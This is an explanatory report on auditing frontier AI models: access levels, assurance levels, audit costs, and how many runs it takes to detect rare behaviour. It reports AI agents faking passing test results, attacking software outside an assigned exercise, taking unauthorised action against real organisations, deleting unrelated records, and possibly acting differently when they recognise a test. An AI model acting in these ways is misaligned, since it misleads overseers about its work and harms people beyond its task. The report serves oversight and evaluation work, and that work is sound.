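# Cheap and costly audits of frontier AI models: price, root-cause analysis and the detection of emergent dangerous behaviour

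## Surface audits and root-cause audits: the basic terms

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of the company that built it, meant to tell others how far they can trust it. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing in general as a systematic and independent process of gathering and weighing evidence about an entity's actions or properties and reporting the result to those with a stake in it. Earlier AI audits mostly checked a single application, such as a recruitment tool or a medical diagnosis program, against requirements fixed in advance. This approach does not suit large language models well, because they learn from huge collections of text and can then write, program and answer questions, so nobody can list all their uses beforehand.

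A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) is no more than a year behind the best, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear. The paper counts whole systems as well as models, where a system is the model plus the instructions, filters, tools and other software through which people reach it. It reserves "frontier AI auditing" for outside scrutiny with deep access to non-public information, and stated in January 2026 that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. Most people in the field use "audit" more loosely, for nearly any serious outside test.

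### Who audits, and when

Developers test their own models first, and outside evaluators then test them by agreement with the developer. Brundage and colleagues list two non-profits among these evaluators: METR, which assesses what models can do on their own and how companies manage the risk, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models. SecureBio tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology, and the company Irregular tests their hacking skills. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also examine models before release. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of dedicated safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people full-time.

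Outside evaluators have usually been brought in late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often tested the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model that the developer was about to release. They also had little time with it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. Apollo Research objects to testing this late because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, well before there was a final checkpoint to test. Apollo was seeking a role inside the companies when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless.

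Some audits now start earlier. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers, depending on the task. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine, among other things, whether training itself rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

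### One failure, two audits

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software on the user's behalf, to repair a billing program so that its tests pass. The agent cannot repair the program but reports that all tests passed.

A surface audit tests and scores a model's outputs without trying to explain them. The auditors might set the agent 500 such jobs, compare each report with the real test results, and find 15 fakes, a rate of 3 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) A run is one complete attempt by the model at one test task, so this audit took 500 runs. A customer can use the result to decide whether 3 per cent is tolerable, and the developer can check whether the next version does better. But the auditors don't know what produces the fakes, so they have no particular reason to expect the same rate on a different kind of job.

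A root-cause audit looks for the cause of the failure in the model's training, its internals, the surrounding software or the developer's process. This failure has several possible causes. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a numerical score, called a reward signal, strengthens whatever scored well. If the score depended on the agent's report and nobody checked the code, training rewarded faking. The training data may instead have contained thousands of logs in which "all tests passed" follows every edit, so that the agent learned to repeat the phrase without any intent to deceive. The scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps, may also cut off long test output before the line that reports the failure. Or the instructions may have told the agent not to come back until everything passed,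 and left it no way to report that it couldn't finish.

An engineer can probably fix the scaffold in an afternoon, whereas a bad reward signal may call for retraining, and the model has probably learned more from it than this one habit. So root-cause auditors also want to know whether a fix will hold. A developer who adds "never misreport test results" to the instructions might bring the rate to zero on those 500 jobs while the agent keeps inventing speed measurements, which nobody scored. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know the tests can change the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

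Neither "surface audit" nor "root-cause audit" is an established term. The published frameworks sort audits by how much the auditors can see or how confident they can be in their conclusions.

### What auditors can see

The usual terms for access come from software testing. With **black-box access**, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to count the fakes, then vary the instructions and count again.

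**Grey-box access** gives the auditor more than the model's outputs but less than full access. The auditor may see token probabilities (the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word) or the raw reasoning text that many models write before they answer. The auditor may also get a version of the model without its safeguards. In the billing case, the reasoning text could contain the agent's plan to fake the result.

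An auditor with **white-box access** can work on the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

**Outside-the-box access** covers training data, code, logs, documents and staff. Casper and colleagues introduced this category, which is independent of white-box access. An auditor could read every training log without having access to the weights, or have the weights without knowing how the developer computed the reward. If the reward signal caused the faking, the direct evidence is in the developer's code and records.

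The boundaries between these categories are not settled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count access to raw reasoning text and to model versions without safety training as black-box, and some fine-tuning as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues put reasoning text under black-box access in one table and under grey-box in another. Two audits reported as "grey-box" may therefore have given auditors quite different access, so it is safer to check the list of what they received.

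How much the deeper kinds of access add to an audit is a matter for experiment, and researchers have run some.

### What a model can do, and what it does

A capability is something a model can do, while a tendency (also called a "propensity") is something it does when nobody pushes it. The coding agent can either report a failed test honestly or fake a pass, and the concern is which it does and how often.

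Capabilities and tendencies call for different tests. One verified success shows that a model has a capability, at least some of the time, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because better elicitation might have worked. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, more computation or fine-tuning. A tendency is how often a model does something under given circumstances, so an auditor who coaches the model towards the behaviour no longer measures what it does by itself. Developers also respond differently to the two kinds of finding. NPR explains that a strong result in hacking or biology may lead a developer to make the public version refuse certain tasks, whereas lying, or doing things nobody assigned, may lead it to disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

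"Emergent" can describe both capabilities and behaviours, which causes some confusion. An emergent capability is an ability that is absent or unmeasurable in smaller or earlier models and appears in larger or later ones without anyone designing it. Mökander and colleagues note that a model's general performance is predictable as developers scale it up, but its performance on specific tasks can be unpredictable. Some reported cases may be artefacts of measurement. Casper and colleagues cite work showing that prompt-based tests can mislead researchers about emergent capabilities. An emergent behaviour is a tendency that training produced without anyone intending it. Faking test results would be an example if the reward signal turned out to be the cause.

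Audits miss new capabilities and unintended behaviours for different reasons. They miss a new capability because nobody thought to test for it, or because the elicitation was too weak to bring it out. They may miss an unintended behaviour because it is rare or depends on circumstances that the test did not reproduce. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how the model acts. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about this more as models become better at recognising tests. Stronger elicitation helps reveal missed capabilities but does little to reveal a behaviour that shows up once in ten thousand ordinary jobs.

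### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose sorting audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Typically a few weeks, at most a small number of months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; reasoning text and token scores; a limited set of internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documentation and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment |
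| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; internal safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
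| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years for the lead auditor | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; significant safety gaps; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself or collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply chains |
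| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo resembles AAL-2 in length and access but is narrower, because an AAL-2 audit also looks at company practices more broadly.

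The first blind spot listed in the AAL-1 row is that an audit at this level cannot detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. This matters a great deal because a determined misuser with months to spare may well supply that elicitation. A clean AAL-1 report on hacking therefore means only that standard methods brought out nothing alarming in the time available, and the model may still have the skill.

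These lists of what each level can and cannot detect are based on expert judgement, not measured detection rates. Detection rates are hard to measure with an ordinary model because no one knows how many faults the auditors missed. Researchers therefore use planted-flaw models. They train a model to have a known hidden fault, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and see whether the auditors find it.

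### Price, access and causes

Price, depth of access and the search for causes usually rise together, but not always, so the table is not a single scale from cheap and shallow to expensive and explanatory. Deep access takes up the developer's staff time and requires security measures, auditors need longer to use it, and many causes leave traces only in weights or logs. The paper's own rough estimates range from about $300,000 for the smallest AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year at the top level.

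The three are still separate. The AALs grade confidence in a conclusion, which can be as simple as "the company followed its release procedure". Embedded evaluators don't have to look for causes either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) centres their work on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims, and evaluators can show that a claim is false without learning why.

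Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They argue that a full description of the training data will not make up for missing white-box access when the fault is a backdoor (a hidden trigger that sets off some behaviour), and that extra documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them. They do accept that one kind of access can sometimes partly make up for another. For instance, token probabilities let an evaluator reach a firm estimate from fewer runs, which partly compensates for a short deadline.

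In the coding agent example, an auditor who pays for 50,000 long runs through an ordinary public interface is still doing a surface audit, though a very expensive one. Another auditor deletes one sentence from the agent's instructions, repeats the jobs and sees the agent stop faking results. She has found at least part of the cause with black-box access, and paid only for the extra runs. A third might fine-tune the weights only to see how high the model can score on a hacking test, which requires white-box access but does not explain why the agent fakes its results.

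## What the parts of an audit cost

One part of an auditor's bill rises with every run, and the other parts mostly do not. As a sum:

**price = (tasks × runs per task × cost per run) + task building + human comparison runs + expert labour + secure access + the developer's own staff time**

The bracket covers the cost of testing, which in the coding-agent example was 500 jobs × 1 run × the cost per run. Task building means writing the jobs and a reliable way of scoring them. Human comparison runs are attempts by people at the same tasks. Without them, it is hard to know whether a score of 40 per cent is alarming. Expert labour is the work of the auditors who design the tests, study the results and write the report. Secure access means the locked-down machines, legal agreements and security checks that a developer wants before outsiders get access to anything confidential. The developer also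 pays its own engineers to answer questions and fetch records, even if that cost never appears on the auditor's bill.

Researchers have published good figures for the bracket but very few for the rest. Nobody seems to have published an itemised bill for an audit of a frontier model, so any complete budget has to combine measured prices with guesses.

### The price of a run

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine sets of tasks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The average was $1.84 a run, but individual runs cost from a fraction of a cent to tens of dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks the leaderboard's costs down by task. On a set of 50 software repairs, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents for the cheapest configuration to $32 for the most expensive, with a median of $3.26.

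Most of this spread comes from the price of the model and the amount of text it processes. Suppose an agent reads 500,000 tokens and writes 10,000 in one job. (These amounts are invented, but agents do read a lot, because the scaffold usually resends the whole history to the model at each step.) The job costs $8.25 with Claude Opus 4.1, which in September 2025 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. It costs about five cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 and $0.40 per million.

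The Hugging Face community article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many kinds of test. It also promotes the EvalEval Coalition's format for sharing test results. Each figure below is the price of one pass, in which one model or agent attempts every task in the set once.

| Test set | What one pass involves | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Questions in 42 categories | $85 to $10,926 in model fees (2022) |
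| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | 165 questions that need web research | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering tasks of up to 8 hours | $140 to $840, computing only |
| MLE-Bench | 75 data-science competitions, 24 hours each | About $5,500 |
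| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 |

The headline figures match the original papers fairly well. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 12-hour run on one paper costs $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading the results with another model adds $66 per paper, bringing the total to $9,320. The runs also use a graphics processor for 240 hours, which raises the total to about $9,700 at Hugging Face's assumed rate of $1.50 an hour. The main experiment used three runs per paper, which would cost about $29,000 for a single model at these prices.

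The article is wrong to describe Ndzomga's total of $46,000 as an independent reproduction of the $40,000. Ndzomga co-wrote the leaderboard paper, and he added up the costs recorded on the same leaderboard once it included more runs. His total confirms the bookkeeping but doesn't show what a separate team would have paid.

Hugging Face says the leaderboard would cost $320,000 if every combination of model and test set had eight runs per task. This figure is $40,000 × 8, and nobody has spent it. Kapoor and colleagues mostly ran each task only once because repeats were too expensive, so they could not put error bars on most of their scores. They also left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the Online Mind2Web tests because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything they did run.

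All these prices are for models from 2025 or earlier, and some are too high because they ignore the discount that providers give on text a model has already processed. Prices also fall quickly. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though he doubts whether anyone can count on that continuing. Auditors of frontier models benefit less than these rates suggest, because they always need the newest model and often have to let it reason at length. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing costs "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". People who do the same run later get the saving, so if the trend held, a run that costs an auditor $400 today would cost a misuser at most about $45 a year from now.

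### Why question sets shrink and agent tests do not

Auditors can cut costs by using fewer tasks, which works very well for simple question sets. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, a large collection of question-answering and similar tests from Stanford. They found that a tenth of the roughly 65,000 examples in its core part ranked 37 models in nearly the same order as the full set.

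They then designed a procedure that first tests a new model on a very small sample of questions. If the model is clearly not among the leaders, testing stops there. Otherwise it gets a larger sample, and so on up to the full set. On seven models they had not used to design the procedure, it cut computing by a factor of up to 200 and changed the rankings only slightly.

The usual figure of a 100 to 200 times saving is real, but it depends on conditions that matter for an audit. The saving came from dropping questions within each category. When Perlitz and colleagues dropped whole categories, the rankings became unreliable. The saving was also largest for weak models, because the procedure deliberately tests models near the top of the ranking most thoroughly. A frontier model will probably be among those, and so will get the long version of the test.

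Agent tests can be shortened much less. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents had solved, using reasoning from the statistics of school exams. If a fraction *p* of candidates solve a problem, the information it gives about their relative ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when half of them solve it and about 0.05 when one in twenty does, so the harder problem is about a fifth as useful for ranking. The filter removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and left the ranking largely unchanged. That makes the tests 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter, a little less than the "2 to 3.5 times" that Hugging Face reports.

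Agent tests can be compressed much less, partly because they have fewer tasks to remove. HELM has thousands of questions for each skill, while most agent tests have between 50 and 300 tasks in total. The tasks are also less alike. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks from the same set was only 0.03 to 0.30, so success at one task is a weak predictor of success at another. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, so a compressed test has to keep ranking agents correctly when the scaffold changes. Each remaining task still requires a complete run, which may take dozens of steps. According to Hugging Face, there is no general method for compressing tests in which the agent has to train its own model, such as MLE-Bench.

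Even the modest saving on agent tests is of doubtful use to an auditor. The filtered tests preserved agents' rankings much better than their actual scores. Using the best selection method for each test set, Ndzomga could explain 90 per cent of the variation in agents' full scores under easy conditions, but only 65 per cent when the agent used an unfamiliar scaffold. He advises against using short tests to support claims about absolute capability, which are the claims audits usually make. It is more helpful to know that a model can break into a company network than that it ranks third at hacking.

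The filter also removes every task that fewer than 30 per cent of earlier agents solved. Those tasks are mostly noise for ranking, but they may be the ones an auditor should keep, because a new dangerous capability would first appear as a success on a task that no earlier model could do. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full set after a large jump in capability, which for frontier models could mean after most releases.

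### Hard tasks and human comparisons

Someone has to write the tasks. For each of its 20 papers, PaperBench needed a marking scheme that broke the work into small pass-or-fail items, 8,316 in total. Starace and colleagues wrote each scheme with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper from first reading to final approval. They had trouble training other people to write the schemes well enough. Kapoor and colleagues report that even connecting an existing test to new software took up to a person-week before they built shared tools for it.

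Some audit tasks need very expensive materials. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a client who asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said he would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. At those prices, a test with ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before the first run. The auditors also could not rely on reusing a flaw for long, because it would no longer be unpublished once someone reported it.

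This is one executive's account of one market, and a cheaper method may exist. A frontier AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. An evaluator might understandably hesitate to test this, because the test would involve attacking other people's software.

Human comparison runs are expensive because long tasks take people a long time. PaperBench recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. The participants worked part-time over as much as four weeks. After the first week the researchers extended only the best attempt at each paper, which presumably limited the cost. On three of the papers the best human attempt reached 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, against 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1 model.

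RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, allows a comparison of human and machine costs. It drew on 71 attempts by human experts, with a limit of 8 hours per task, for a total of up to 568 hours. At $150 an hour, which is a guess, those attempts would cost up to about $85,000. One pass by an AI agent needs at most $840 of computing, plus model fees.

Developers and auditors can reuse tasks and human results on later models, so if ten audits share a test, each bears a tenth of the cost of building it. This works only until the test becomes too easy for new models or its answers end up in their training data. Canal's client wanted a harder hacking test because many frontier models already score highly on the routine ones.

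### Experts, secure access and the developer's time

Only rough estimates exist for the cost of whole audits. Brundage and colleagues put an AAL-1 audit at around $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They attach "very high uncertainty" to these figures and do not break them down by part of the audit. They add that automation could lower the price, though rising stakes may require enough extra computing to cancel the saving.

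Running the entire leaderboard, with nine models and nine test sets, would use 7 to 13 per cent of an AAL-1 budget. If the estimates are roughly right, most of the money must go on something other than ordinary agent tests. It probably goes on salaries, although very long runs or a serious elicitation effort could also account for much of it.

Secure access is harder to price, partly because the arrangements are still new. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored machines that the developer issues. The test environment should also prevent the developer from watching the tests, so that the developer cannot train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one technical approach, using PySyft software and processors that keep data sealed off from their operator, but only on small systems not in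 commercial use.

Usage limits can also keep auditors from running tests they have the money for. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic capped spending at $5,000 a month by default, even for customers in its highest tier, and required a special application to spend more. Some outside testers told Axios that they share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. An auditor with $300,000 for runs may be unable to spend it before the release date.

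### Which parts grow when auditors look for a cause

A surface audit compares the agent with a standard, whereas a root-cause audit compares the agent with altered versions of itself. This adds a multiplier to the testing bracket:

**tasks × settings × runs per task × cost per run**

Suppose the auditors in the billing case suspect both the scaffold that cuts off long output and the instruction not to come back until everything passes. Each can be present or absent, so there are four combinations to test. With four suspected causes there are sixteen. Changing one at a time would reduce the sixteen to five, including the original, but the auditors would then miss a failure that occurs only when two causes coincide.

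Kapoor and colleagues could see in their records where agents went wrong, but not whether correcting the error would have led to success or to another error. To establish why a run failed, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the mistake and let the run continue from there. They write that this was "beyond our computational budget", although that budget had covered 21,730 runs.

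The other costs grow too. Experts have to form hypotheses and rule them out one by one, and nobody can predict how many there will be. If they suspect the reward signal or the training data, the auditors need the developer's code and logs, so secure access becomes a real expense and the developer's engineers have to explain the records. Brundage and colleagues' methods for AAL-2 already include reproducing some of the developer's own tests and interviewing staff in several departments. Retraining part of the model to check the explanation adds a computing cost that a surface audit doesn't have.

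Two costs, those of tasks and human comparison runs, may not rise in a root-cause audit. The audit can reuse the tasks that exposed the failure, though it needs new ones to check that a fix works elsewhere. It often needs no human comparison runs, because people's scores don't help explain why an agent fakes its results.

### Two budgets for the coding agent

The budgets below are illustrative. The surface audit is the one described earlier, which runs 500 jobs once each. The root-cause column shows the auditors' extra spending after they find 15 faked reports. They run the 15 jobs behind those reports and 35 similar ones 20 times each in all four combinations of scaffold and instructions. They also go through the training records, retrain a copy of the model with a corrected reward signal, and test the retrained copy on the 500 old jobs and 500 new ones.

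All the figures here are assumptions. The price of $10 a run is between the measured median of $3.26 and the maximum of $32 for software repairs. The price of $2.50 an hour for an H100 processor is the rate Hugging Face uses. The $150 an hour for staff and the sums for secure access are guesses, not based on published prices.

| Part | Surface audit | Root-cause work on top |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 × $10 = $5,000 | (50 × 4 × 20 + 1,000) × $10 = $50,000 |
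| Retraining experiment | None | 10,000 processor-hours × $2.50 = $25,000 |
| Task building | 500 jobs × 1 hour × $150 = $75,000 | 500 new jobs × 1 hour × $150 = $75,000 |
| Human comparison runs | None | None |
| Expert labour | 2 people × 4 weeks × 40 hours × $150 = $48,000 | 4 people × 16 weeks × 40 hours × $150 = $384,000 |
| Secure access | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's staff time | 40 hours × $150 = $6,000 | 600 hours × $150 = $90,000 |
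| **Total** | **$139,000** | **$724,000** |

On these assumptions, looking for the cause of a failure costs about five times as much as finding the failure. It takes ten times as many runs, but runs make up only 7 per cent of the bill, while expert labour makes up more than half. The total therefore depends most on the assumed 16 weeks of expert labour.

The split is very different for long tasks. If each run cost $400, as on PaperBench, the surface audit would cost $334,000 and the root-cause work about $2.7 million, three-quarters of it for runs. The main way to save money would then be to use fewer repeats and settings.

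The search can also end early, as it did for the auditor who deleted one sentence from the instructions. Running the 50 jobs 20 times each with and without that sentence takes 2,000 runs, which cost $20,000, and perhaps two weeks of one person's time, which costs another $12,000. The total of $32,000 is less than a quarter of the cost of the surface audit. The $724,000 figure applies when the easy explanations fail and the cause lies somewhere in training.

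### When more money buys nothing new

The leaderboard results give some reason to doubt that a bigger budget makes a better audit. On Online Mind2Web, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and solved 40 per cent of the tasks, while one built on GPT-5 cost $171 and solved 42 per cent.

The two agents in this comparison used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison helps a customer choose between products but does not show what an auditor would get by spending nine times as much on examining one model. Both passes covered the same 300 tasks, and an auditor learned about as much from the cheap one as from the expensive one.

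A better test keeps the model the same and spends more on it. Kapoor and colleagues did this by giving models more room to reason before acting. Accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons and rose in the other 15. (They write in their abstract that accuracy fell in the majority of runs, which their detailed results do not establish.) On six of the nine test sets, higher token use went with higher accuracy. Extra reasoning evidently helps sometimes, and an auditor who wants to know the most a model can do has to try it. The grading of PaperBench is a clearer case of waste. Using o1 as the grader cost $830 per paper and using o3-mini cost $66, but their scores for agreement with human graders were 0.84 and 0.83.

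What matters, I think most auditors would agree, is whether the money goes on more of the same evidence or on a new kind.

Repeating runs adds more of the same kind of data, but it shows how erratic an agent is, which a single run per task cannot. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent on one run to 25 per cent when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. The returns diminish, however, since eight times as many runs reduce the random error from run to run only to about a third of its original size.

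Repeating a test makes its score more precise but doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. An agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks in the original version of TAU-bench, because doing nothing is the right answer to many requests.

Kapoor and colleagues found a worse fault in the same test set by searching the records of their runs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to look for described behaviour in long transcripts. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with the test's official scaffold, which shows the model some worked examples first. Those examples included actual tasks from the test, so they threw out all the results from that scaffold. By their own account, they would never have caught the leak from the scores, and another $1,000 of runs would only have made the inflated scores look more reliable.

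The records also showed differences between failures that had received the same score. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details while failing the task. In the airline tests, some agents had charged the wrong card or booked the wrong class of seat. People checked 36 of the airline transcripts that Docent had flagged and agreed with 94 per cent of the flags. They did not check the unflagged transcripts, so nobody knows how many such failures Docent missed.

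## Why a few test runs miss rare behaviour

If a coding agent fakes its test results in 3 per cent of jobs, an auditor who watches only one job will probably see nothing wrong. She can use simple probability to work out how many jobs she has to watch, provided that they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in the next.

### How many runs it takes

Let *p* be the chance that the behaviour occurs in one run. The chance that it doesn't occur is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it occurs in none of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance of seeing it at least once is:

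**1 − (1 − p)^n**

At 3 per cent, ten runs give the auditor a 26 per cent chance of catching a fake, and a hundred runs give her 95 per cent. To find the number of runs for 95 per cent confidence, she sets the chance of seeing nothing at 5 per cent and solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *n*:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

For the coding agent this comes to 99 runs. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the number of runs needed is roughly 3/*p*, which doubles when the behaviour is half as common.

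Auditors often face the reverse problem of having to say how common a behaviour could still be when *n* runs have shown no sign of it. The usual answer is the highest rate at which a clean result would still happen 5 per cent of the time. Solving the same equation for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the 500 billing jobs had produced no fakes, the auditors could have claimed a rate below 0.6 per cent, and a customer running 10,000 jobs a day might still have received 60 fakes a day. The approximation is poor for very small samples. After five clean runs it gives 60 per cent, while the exact formula gives 45 per cent.

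### What the UK institute's tests would have missed

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether OpenAI's models, when given a hacking exercise, would attack software that was not part of it. The test ran in a simulation, without the filters that normally block hacking. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs used up their budget early in an attack, according to AISI's report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), so these rates may be too low.

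AISI had encountered the same kind of behaviour by accident two months earlier, on the real internet. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, though AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. Only one of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs was affected, so by subtraction Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine.

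The table applies the formulas to these rates as if the runs had been independent.

| Model and test | Share of runs | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simulation | 29.2% | 3% | 9 |
| Mythos 5, July incident | 9 of 43 (20.9%) | 10% | 13 |
| All seven models, July incident | 10 of 122 (8.2%) | 43% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulation | 6.3% | 52% | 47 |
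| GPT-5.6 Sol, July incident | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 75% | 104 |

The pooled figure of 36 runs doesn't describe any one model. It would be more than enough for Mythos 5 and far too few for Sol, if Sol's single affected run reflects its true rate. The other five models had 44 runs between them, about nine each, and took no unauthorised action. But nine clean runs rule out only rates above 28 per cent, so the results cannot show that any of the five was safer than Mythos 5.

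GPT-5.5's result of zero is also uncertain, because AISI tested that model on a smaller set of starting conditions. If AISI ran it 30 times (a number invented for illustration), its true rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, which is above Sol's.

Long tests make small samples hard to avoid. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Those 12 successes are ample evidence of a capability, but if auditors had watched the same runs for an unwanted side behaviour and seen none, they could have ruled out only rates above 22 per cent. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 a run, so the 47 runs needed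 to catch a behaviour as common as Sol's would cost about $7,900 and take a month if run one after another.

### One run per task

Many agent tests run each task only once, as Kapoor and colleagues mostly had to do on their leaderboard. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured what single runs miss, using 2,128 runs of nine models on 20 tasks. The models worked in a simulated company's customer-service and IT-support systems, where they could do lasting damage, for instance by deleting unrelated records or pushing through a change that a board had to approve first. Every run started with a fresh copy of the database, and a program compared the database before and after, so the results did not rely on the agent's own account. Models typically had 8 runs on most tasks and 16 on six of them, and three models had 32 runs on the task with the approval board.

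Models from all six families in the study did damage, but no model did so in every run of a task. The highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. Across the 13 pairs of model and task where damage occurred, a single run would miss it 80 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run of that task would miss the damage 84 per cent of the time, and an auditor would need 18 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

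These miss rates are for a single task, whereas an audit covers many. The smallest model in the study did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks. If a single run missed the damage on each of these 80 per cent of the time, running every task once would miss all seven only about 21 per cent of the time. So an audit with one run per task would probably have caught the weak model and passed Opus, the kind of model that frontier audits are meant to check. Khurdi warns against concluding that capability itself makes models do damage on fewer tasks, because the models also differ in family and training.

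Khurdi discloses weaknesses in the 80 per cent figure. It comes from the models used to calibrate the tasks, and the tasks were meant to produce failures of intermediate frequency, so it doesn't estimate how often an audit of ordinary office work would miss damage. Three models that Khurdi had kept out of the design gave 57.5 per cent, but over only five pairs, and the plan fixed in advance required at least eight. Weighting those pairs by the number of damaging runs instead of equally lowers the result to 49.4 per cent.

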